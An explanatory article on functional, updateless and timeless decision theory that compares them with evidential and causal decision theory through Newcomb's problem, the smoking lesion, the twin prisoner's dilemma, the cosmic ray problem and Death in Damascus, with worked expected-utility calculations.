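# Functional and updateless decision theory: predictions of one's own choice and predictions of independent events

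## Newcomb's problem and what it means for a prediction to be independent of a choice

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT) are three related theories of rational choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and writers on the discussion forum LessWrong began developing them around 2009. They differ most visibly from older rival theories when a predictor is involved. In this literature, a predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts what an agent will choose and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

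An agent that follows functional or updateless decision theory reasons as though the prediction would have been different if its reasoning had led to a different choice. It does not reason this way about everything correlated with its choice. If people who choose as it does tend to have some disease, but the disease has a cause that the agent's reasoning has no bearing on, the agent treats the disease as settled and ignores the correlation. Critics doubt that anyone can distinguish these two kinds of correlation, and the older evidential and causal decision theories already disagree about what makes a fact independent of a choice.

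### Acts, states and three kinds of independence

Decision theorists usually set out a decision problem as a table. Each row is an act available to the agent, and each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects the outcome. Each cell holds an outcome and its utility, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its state. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

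The method goes wrong if the states depend on the acts. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam and uses "pass" and "fail" as the states. Not studying is more fun whether the student passes or fails, so it dominates studying. But the student has forgotten that studying raises the chance of a pass. Schwarz puts that chance at 90% with study and 20% without. He sets the utilities with study at 1 for a pass and −8 for a fail, and without study at 5 for a pass and −2 for a fail. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

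So the states must be independent of the acts, but "independent" has at least three senses. A state is *logically* independent of an act if all four combinations are possible: act and state, act without state, state without act, and neither. It is *probabilistically* independent if supposing the act doesn't change the agent's probability for the state, so that P(state | act) = P(state). It is *causally* independent if the act doesn't causally influence whether the state holds.

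Logical independence is too weak to help. Even the student's faulty table satisfies it, since people do study and fail. The two standard theories differ over which of the other two senses to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires probabilistic independence, or, equivalently, lets the probabilities shift with the act. The agent chooses the act that would be the best news, which is the act *a* with the highest value of

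EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*.

Causal decision theory (CDT) requires causal independence. The agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The "do" means the agent imagines an outside intervention setting its act, works out the causal effects, and holds everything else fixed.

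In most everyday decisions the formulas agree, because an act correlates only with what it brings about. In those cases EDT has the advantage of simplicity, since conditional probability is well understood, while philosophers have long argued over what causation is. Schwarz cites Bertrand Russell's wish to drop the word "cause" from philosophy.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in which the formulas disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In Nozick's version, the agent faces a being and has enormous confidence in that being's power to predict the agent's choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) expresses that confidence as a number.

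An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice, and she put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
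|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal lists several conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor cannot see the future, and no influence runs backwards in time. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and may change its mind. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Only the money counts, and there is no later round in which a reputation could help. Finally, nothing the agent knows about itself, including how its deliberation is going, should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy. This last condition is important because an agent with private reasons to think itself an exception could no longer use the 99% figure.

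The state of the opaque box is logically independent of the choice, since the predictor sometimes errs and all four combinations of choice and box state are possible. It is also causally independent, since the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. It is not probabilistically independent, because the agent should think a full box far more likely given that it takes one box than given that it takes two.

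An EDT agent therefore uses different probabilities in the two rows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the higher figure as $999,000 in their discussion of EDT, but they give the correct $990,000 a few pages later.) With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the problem does not require a near-infallible predictor.

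A CDT agent uses the same probability in both rows, because taking a box does not affect what is in it. Call the probability that the opaque box is full *p*:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. A competent predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

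Both sides agree that one-boxers tend to leave richer, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to take one box. Schwarz notes on behalf of two-boxers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket would make no one rich. On this view, the one-boxers who won a million were lucky to be offered a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Schwarz also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without asking her, so it seems odd to do the opposite. One-boxers answer that money is the only goal in the problem, and that anyone can see which group ends up with more of it.

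According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### The smoking lesion problem

EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but the standard reason for one-boxers to reject it is a medical case that goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In a 1980 passage reproduced in Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Skyrms imagined that a lesion caused both hardened arteries and a taste for cholesterol. He wrote that a man who believed this would be a fool to refuse Eggs Benedict in order to "make it the case" that he had no lesion. Skyrms then made the same point about smoking, using the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a common genetic cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer.

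Yudkowsky and Soares state the modern version of the smoking lesion problem with payoffs. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither observe nor control whether it has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

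Economists and doctors call this confounding, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses it to explain what the two formulas measure. The evidential formula compares people who smoke with people who don't, so the lesion confounds the comparison. The causal formula avoids this by comparing two hypothetical versions of the whole population, one in which everybody smokes and one in which nobody does.

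The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper observed in 1978 that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. With new labels, one table of probabilities and payoffs serves for both:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Act that forgoes $1,000 | Take one box | Refrain |
| Act that secures $1,000 | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Hidden fact about the agent | Disposition to take one box or two | Absence or presence of the lesion |
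| Prize of $1,000,000 | Full box | No fatal cancer |
| Chance of the prize, given the act that forgoes $1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of the prize, given the act that secures $1,000 | 1% | 1% |

The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent refrains because it values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. A CDT agent smokes because it finds smoking better by $1,000, whatever its chance of having the lesion. The two problems match exactly only if everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume when they relabel the model. But an EDT agent would still refrain if smokers were only about a tenth of a percentage point more likely than abstainers to have the lesion.

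Here most people side with CDT. Schwarz recalls that tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the idea that smoking and cancer have a common cause, because they assumed that people would keep smoking if they believed it. An EDT agent with that belief would quit smoking.

The example has defects. If the lesion works by causing a love of smoking, an agent who has it could presumably notice the craving, and smoking would then provide no further evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells based his "tickle defence" of EDT on this point. It allows an EDT agent to smoke, but the agent then also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation the agent fears would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused", keep it for its history, and rest their case against EDT on a blackmail problem to which the tickle defence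 does not apply.

### One correlation or two?

An EDT agent takes one box and refrains from smoking, while a CDT agent takes two boxes and smokes. Many people would like to take one box *and* smoke, but Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent can consistently do so. The correlation in Newcomb's problem exists because someone predicted the agent's choice, whereas the one in the smoking lesion problem exists because a lesion causes both smoking and the disease. This difference raises the question of whether a theory of choice should treat the two problems alike.

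There is a serious case for saying yes. In both problems, something the agent's act cannot affect has already determined whether the agent gets the million. The distinction between a forecast and a shared cause is also less sharp than it seems, because a predictor who scans a brain on Monday is reading a state that will help cause the choice on Tuesday. That brain state is a common cause of the forecast and the act, much as the lesion is a common cause of the cancer and the smoking.

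The case for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differently begins with a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, which Yudkowsky and Soares repeat. Suppose we offer a CDT agent two binding commitments: one to take a single box, effective before the predictor makes her forecast, and one not to smoke, effective before any cancer spreads. The agent will accept the first because it makes a full box much more likely, and reject the second because it does nothing for the agent's health. So by CDT's own standard, the problems differ in a way that matters to a decision. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still take both boxes, arguing that a commitment made before the forecast influences it, unlike a choice made afterwards. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that the problems still differ once the boxes are full.

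How the predictor works may also matter, even to a defender of CDT. Neal argues that a predictor who relies on statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough to create the problem, and that the agent should then take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Its choice might then determine whether the predictor fills the opaque box, so a CDT agent takes only that box.

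TDT, UDT and FDT use a fourth kind of independence, in which an event is independent if it would be the same whatever the agent's decision procedure concluded, even if it correlates with the choice. The cancer is independent in this sense, but on these theories the forecast is not, because the predictor made it by modelling the agent's decision procedure. FDT calls the link between the forecast and the procedure subjunctive dependence.

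### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had discussed a timeless decision theory (TDT) on LessWrong but had not published it. In August 2009 Wei Dai, another contributor, wrote that there seemed little hope of its appearing soon and posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a program that must choose its output for a given input, and to count the consequences of that choice everywhere the program, or a logically equivalent one, runs. The name "updateless" came later, and in February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT, the earlier idea, came out in 2010, after Dai's first post. LessWrong's summary of TDT gives its slogan as the claim that agents should decide as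 if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they implement.

TDT and Dai's theory had similar aims, but according to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, TDT adopted CDT's way of reasoning about interventions, while Dai's theory stayed closer to EDT's conditional probabilities. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI picked out two ideas from this work as the promising ones: choosing policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. They wanted a decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published FDT in October 2017 and acknowledged similar earlier ideas in the work of Dai, David Gauthier, Gary Drescher, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham.

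FDT did not simply replace its predecessors. Soares has said that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs. In a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition, described FDT as an "umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories", meant to illustrate the main points without too many commitments. He wrote that FDT was vague partly by design, and he thought UDT illustrated most of the disputed points more concretely.

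## How functional decision theory decides what varies with a choice

Suppose two calculators are both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, because both machines compute the same function on the same numbers. This holds even if they differ in design and neither sends the other a signal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of such machines "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. Each answer is good evidence of the other even though a stray cosmic ray might corrupt one screen.

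Now suppose that one calculator is in Paris, the other is in Tokyo, and both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours match without any subjunctive dependence between them. When an FDT agent considers choosing differently, it assumes that an accurate forecast of its choice would change too, like the Tokyo calculator's answer, but that a disease correlated with its choice would stay the same, like that calculator's colour.

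The colour example is easier than the smoking lesion problem because the colours match by coincidence, whereas smoking and cancer have a common cause. But the verdict would be the same if the colours had a common cause too. Even if both calculators were pink because their factory paints everything pink, a different answer to the sum would not change the colour of either one.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but two at opposite ends of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accordingly define the relation in terms of implementations of the same function, which have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". Ordinary causal dependence is a special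 case. For example, a scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. FDT therefore includes the effects that CDT includes and adds others.

A predictor's forecast can vary with the agent's choice even if the predictor is not a copy of the agent. She needs some representation of how the agent decides, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and her representation is perfect, the forecast always matches the choice. A less accurate representation weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

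### Setting the output of the decision function

An FDT agent needs a probability distribution and a graph to model its situation. The graph's nodes stand for facts, such as what the agent does or what a box contains, and its arrows show which facts depend on which. A CDT agent uses the same kind of model, but all the arrows in its graph are causal. FDT's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions. One such node might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Another node, called F here, stands for the output of the agent's own decision function, given its model and observations.

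The agent then works through its options:

1. It takes one available act, *a*, and sets F to *a*.
2. It follows the arrows out of F and works out new values for everything they lead to, including its own act and any forecast of that act.
3. It leaves the probabilities of everything else as they were.
4. It calculates the expected utility of the resulting scenario.
5. It repeats the process for the other acts and performs the one with the highest expected utility.

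Yudkowsky and Soares call each of these imagined scenarios a hypothetical and compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent builds hypotheticals to compare its options, without believing them, and then discards them.

CDT follows the same steps from a different starting point. A CDT agent intervenes on the node for its physical act and maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Act = a)) × U(o),

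while an FDT agent maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o).

In the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) sum up the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They add that FDT still tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

A CDT agent updates its probabilities on what it sees, while an FDT agent uses what it sees to determine which node to intervene on, because F stands for the function's output on one particular set of observations. This difference has no effect in the problems below, where the agent chooses without seeing anything that depends on a forecast.

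The agent can reason about F before it knows what its function outputs, just as a model can contain a node for a sum that nobody has worked out yet. The agent learns the value of F by finishing the calculation. The definition of F raises a worry about circularity, because it refers to the agent's model, which itself contains F. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this worry with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Programmers call the technique "quining" and use it to write programs that print their own source code.

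A harder problem is that a function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of the agent's hypotheticals assume something mathematically false. Nobody has a full theory of how to reason from such assumptions, so Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. Causal decision theorists also start from a given graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and FDT has no equivalent method for its graphs.

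### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's twin

In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from F to the agent's act and another runs from F to the forecast, which determines whether the opaque box is full. When the agent hypothetically sets F to "one box", it takes one box and the chance of a full box is 99%. When it sets F to "two boxes", the chance is 1%. The expected utilities are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one box. An EDT agent calculates the same figures by asking what its act would be evidence for, whereas the FDT agent gets them from the arrow between F and the forecast.

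An agent that follows this reasoning can foresee its own conclusion, so it becomes almost certain that it will take one box and 99% certain that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares say it still will not take the extra $1,000, because of how it imagines taking both boxes. It imagines its decision function outputting "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent lets the forecast vary with its choice without believing that any signal travels back in time.

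Two-boxers object that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the act while holding the output of the decision function fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the match between forecast and act, switching to two boxes makes it poorer. They argue that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of the dominance argument, so the argument cannot settle which way is correct. Two-boxers therefore cannot use dominance as a neutral premise, but this reply gives no independent support to FDT's hypotheticals either. Yudkowsky and Soares defend those by appealing to how much utility FDT agents achieve.

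The same dependence can arise without a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent's graph has arrows from F to both choices, so she compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and she cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma has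 the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box.

An FDT agent defects if the other player's decision has nothing to do with the agent's function. No arrow then runs from F to that decision, so the FDT agent defects for the same reason as the CDT agent. Cases between an exact twin and an unrelated player are harder. Soares and Levinstein allow the twin to run only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they acknowledge that FDT then needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has supplied.

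Standard game theory recommends defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even when each player knows the other is rational. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares argues that "rational" here more or less means "follows CDT". If the players instead know that they both follow FDT, they cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to a group of ten, where voting costs an agent $1,000 and she receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know one another's theory stay home unless they already expect the others to vote, but FDT agents vote because each sees that the others are reasoning as she is.

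### The smoking lesion on FDT's graph

In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow leads from F to the act, but none leads from F to the cancer. Setting F to "smoke" or "refrain" doesn't change the chance of cancer, so the agent smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also work out a fuller version, which is more awkward because the lesion changes what the agent wants. With the lesion, the agent values smoking at $1,000. Without it, the agent values smoking at −$1. The agent cannot tell which of these preferences it has. Since different goals make for different decision functions, the graph needs two function nodes, and the lesion determines which of them controls the act. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has the lesion, and *q* the chance that it would smoke if it did not. An agent that does have the lesion then compares:

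- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 reflects the 1% chance of avoiding cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 reflects the 99% chance without it. The term with *q* is the same on both lines because the agent sets the output of only one of the two functions. Smoking has the higher expected value by p × $1,000, or $200 if the chance of the lesion is 20%. A CDT agent would put the advantage at $1,000. The FDT agent's figure is smaller because the function it sets controls the act only if the lesion is present.

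A CDT agent can use the same graph for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, changing only the labels. In both, a hidden fact about the agent influences its act and its chance of the $1,000,000, and no arrow runs from the act to the $1,000,000. An FDT agent needs two graphs, because F has an arrow to the forecast in Newcomb's problem but no arrow to the cancer in the smoking lesion.

| Theory | What the agent varies | Does the chance of a full box change? | Does the chance of cancer change? | Choices |
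|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Its act, treated as evidence | Yes | Yes | One box, refrain |
| CDT | Its act, treated as a cause | No | No | Two boxes, smoke |
| FDT | The output of its decision function | Yes | No | One box, smoke |

FDT's two answers differ only because the arrows in its graphs differ. The formula does not determine where the arrows go, and critics doubt that anything else does.

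Neal makes the smoking lesion problem harder by distinguishing a lesion that affects people's desires from one that affects the rule by which they decide. The second kind makes the problem more like Newcomb's problem. He thinks FDT should recommend smoking even in this case, because what other people with the same decision function do makes no difference to the agent. He suggests that anyone who rejects CDT's answer here should argue about this case before Newcomb's problem, since it is simpler.

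### Timeless decision theory and the chewing-gum gene

Yudkowsky (2010) analysed a case of this second kind in *Timeless Decision Theory*, seven years before the FDT paper. He arrived at TDT by making two changes to causal diagrams, and he too began with calculators. One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both are about to display the result of 678 × 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. She knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and gives each a probability of 50%.

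In a standard causal diagram, an observer who knows the complete physical starting state of both machines can learn nothing more about one display from the other. If she gives each display a 50% chance of showing 669186, the diagram implies a 25% chance that both do. But the machines are doing the same multiplication, so the chance is 50%. Yudkowsky's first change is to add a node for the product, with arrows to both displays. The arrows do not mean that the product physically causes the displays. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, which she cannot remove by inspecting the machines' starting states.

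Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Dai complained that Yudkowsky could have saved people a lot of guessing by mentioning earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied with a LessWrong post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which listed the ideas a reader would need to reconstruct the theory.

His second change is to have the agent represent its own decision as the output of a computation, just as it represents the product. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that computation to the agent's act and to the predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent evaluates each possible output of the computation and returns the one with the best consequences overall. FDT takes the same step. Yudkowsky described TDT's procedure only informally and deferred a formal statement. For a predictor that only estimates what the agent will do, he drew an arrow from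 the agent's computation to the estimate and attached a probability to it. He called his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and thought such diagrams were poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

Yudkowsky's counterpart to the smoking lesion is an imaginary gene, CGTA, that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups, but chewers as a whole die far more often than non-chewers because most chewers have the gene.

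Yudkowsky saw that the correlation would vanish if everyone were a causal decision theorist, because everyone who had read the research would chew gum. To preserve it, he supposed that people without the gene run a decision procedure that leads them to avoid gum, and people with the gene run one that leads them to chew it. His diagram gives each procedure its own node. The gene has an arrow to the abscesses and another to the act, because it determines which procedure controls the act. It has no arrow to either procedure's output, because selecting a procedure does not change its result.

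Suppose a carrier of the gene wonders whether to avoid gum. If his procedure had concluded "avoid gum", it would have done so in every carrier. Nobody would chew, so avoiding gum would not be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. A TDT agent therefore chews gum. A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that the same computation gives one answer in his head and another in everyone else's. According to Yudkowsky, a causal decision theorist makes the same mistake when he imagines taking one box while the predictor's exact simulation of him takes two.

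### The tickle defence

The lesion and the gene count against EDT only if the agent learns something new from her act. Eells's tickle defence is that she doesn't, because she can notice her craving before she acts on it. In statistical terms, the craving "screens off" the disease from the act. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who already knows that she wants grapes gains nothing by refusing to eat them.

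Eells proposed a longer procedure, the meta-tickle defence, for people who cannot easily identify their own motives. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, reconsiders, and repeats until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that this process may never end. He would also have liked a version that recommends chewing gum without also recommending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but EDT gives no reason to use the defence in one problem and not the other.

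Eells also complained that the smoking lesion problem, once fully spelled out, requires agents to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and their calculation assumes an agent that cannot tell which of two sets of preferences it has. They concede that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse" and advise philosophers to abandon the problem. Soares and Levinstein leave it out of their paper for similar reasons. The problem still helps show how FDT's graph works, but it is weak evidence that EDT agents do worse.

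### The cosmic ray problem

For most decisions it makes no difference which of the three theories an agent follows. Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which they must agree: the act causes everything that correlates with it, with the possible exception of F, on which the act itself depends. Then

E(V | a) = E(V | do(Act = a)) = E(V | do(F = a)),

where *V* is the utility the agent ends up with. The condition fails when someone forecasts the agent's choice, and the agent must then decide which of the remaining correlations to respect. In Newcomb's problem CDT agents do badly by respecting too few. Yudkowsky and Soares use the cosmic ray problem to argue that EDT agents respect too many.

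An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. It would then conclude that a ray must have been responsible if it took the $100. An EDT agent therefore treats taking the $100 as evidence that it will owe $1,000, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1 and confirms its belief about itself. A CDT or FDT agent with the same initial belief reasons that taking the money cannot cause a cosmic ray to strike, so it takes the $100, which makes the belief false.

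The EDT agent's loss depends on the belief it starts with. Had it expected to take the $100, it would have treated taking the $1 as a sign of a ray and a net loss of $999, and so would have taken the $100. The problem therefore shows that an expectation of taking the $1 sustains itself once in place, not that EDT agents generally turn down easy money. A defender of EDT can fairly ask how a sensible agent would come to have that expectation. In his exchange with the correspondent, Soares stipulates that the agent knows it takes the $100 if and only if a ray strikes. He points out that one can control an EDT agent by telling it such things about itself, whereas a CDT or FDT agent makes them untrue. For Soares, the whole purpose of running a decision theory is to make bad outcomes impossible, which EDT fails to do in this problem.

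## When an agent can act on an event the predictor cannot foresee

In the cosmic ray problem, a random event could overturn the agent's choice. But an agent whose enemy can predict her may want a random event to determine where she goes, so that the enemy cannot foresee her destination. Whether she will pay for this depends on whether the enemy's forecast varies with her choice under her decision theory.

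### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the enemy from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night and finds Death at his door the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo.

Soares and Levinstein turn the story into a decision problem. An agent in Damascus can stay there for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Otherwise she survives, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death predicts her perfectly, but he chose his city yesterday and cannot change it.

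In an FDT agent's graph, arrows run from F, the output of her decision function, to both her own destination and Death's. If she sets F to "flee", she dies in Aleppo and is $1 poorer. If she sets it to "stay", she dies in Damascus and keeps the dollar, so she stays. An EDT agent also stays, since either choice is conclusive evidence that Death will be wherever she is.

A CDT agent has more trouble, because being sure of either choice gives her a reason to switch to the other. If she is sure she will stay in Damascus, she is also sure that Death will be there, so fleeing to Aleppo seems well worth $1. If she is sure she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo and would rather stay.

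Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) have offered causal decision theorists a way out, based on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. On this view, often called deliberational CDT, the agent should not act on her first calculation, because its result is evidence about what she will do and therefore about where Death is. Let *s* be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. She values her options at

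- Stay: (1 − s) × $1,000
- Flee: s × $1,000 − $1

Suppose she starts with *s* at 0.9. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. She takes this as a sign that she may flee, so she lowers *s* a little and recalculates. The gap shrinks as she repeats this, and closes when *s* reaches 0.5005. Each option then seems to be worth $499.50, and she has no reason to revise further.

This equilibrium determines what she should believe, but causal decision theorists disagree about what she should then do. Joyce permits either act. Arntzenius thinks CDT gives her no further guidance. In the conference version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein assume that she chooses by flipping a mental coin whose odds match her beliefs. They argue that if she regularly faced such problems, a rational estimate of how often she stays would match how often she actually does.

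She then flees 49.95% of the time and dies every time. Each flight wastes a dollar, which is a small loss but hard to defend, since she knew she would die in Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. The agent flees equally often, so she wastes about $500 on average.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed gave the agent a way to escape. In Soares and Levinstein's version, travel to either city is free, and a stranger sells a truly random coin for $1. If the agent buys it, she goes to one city on heads and the other on tails. Death foresees whether she will buy the coin, but he can predict how it lands no better than chance.

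| Theory | Value of going straight to a city | Value of the coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | $0 for either | $499 | Buy |
| EDT | $0 for either | $499 | Buy |
| CDT | At least $500 for one of them | $499 | Refuse |

The FDT agent reasons that if her decision function outputs a city, Death will be there. If it outputs "buy", Death foresees the purchase but still has to pick a city, and the agent has a 50% chance of being in the other one. Her decision function has no influence on how the coin lands, so when she uses this independent event to pick her city, Death's forecast no longer reliably matches her location. Buying the coin is worth half of $1,000, less the $1 price, or $499.

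An EDT agent gets the same figures by treating her act as evidence. She buys the coin because half of those who buy it survive and nobody else does. Under the formal model of EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), an agent should also use a coin against Death.

A CDT agent treats Death's city as independent of everything she might do, so she sees no benefit in randomizing. Let *d* be her probability that he is in Damascus. Staying there is worth (1 − d) × $1,000 and going to Aleppo is worth d × $1,000. These add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more, whatever *d* is. The coin is always worth $499, so she never buys it.

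Death does not have to be perfect for FDT to recommend the coin. Let *r* be his chance of correctly foreseeing the city of an agent who does not buy. Going straight to a city is then worth (1 − r) × $1,000. The coin is still worth $499, because it gives her a 50% chance of missing Death wherever he is. An FDT agent therefore buys if

$499 > (1 − r) × $1,000,

which is true when *r* is above 0.501. Death's accuracy has to exceed 50.1%, only slightly better than chance. EDT has the same threshold. No level of accuracy makes a CDT agent buy.

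### Predictable coins and punished coins

The coin is useful because Death cannot predict it. The agent's own inability to predict it would not be enough. Neal describes someone who makes a choice depend on whether the digits of her phone number have an even sum. She is unlikely to know the answer until she does the sum, so the method feels random to her. But anyone who can model her thoughts and knows the number can do the sum too.

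Soares and Levinstein call such methods pseudo-random. An FDT agent would pay nothing for the method, because she sees that if she relies on the digits, Death will work out where they send her and wait there. A CDT agent at the point of indifference values it at $500, because she treats Death's city as independent of the digits as well. She therefore prefers this useless method, which is free, to a coin that costs $1 and would save her life half the time.

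A predictor can also punish randomising. In a note to his original article on Newcomb's problem, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to choose at random. Neal calls this "an unmotivated restriction" and compares it to penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

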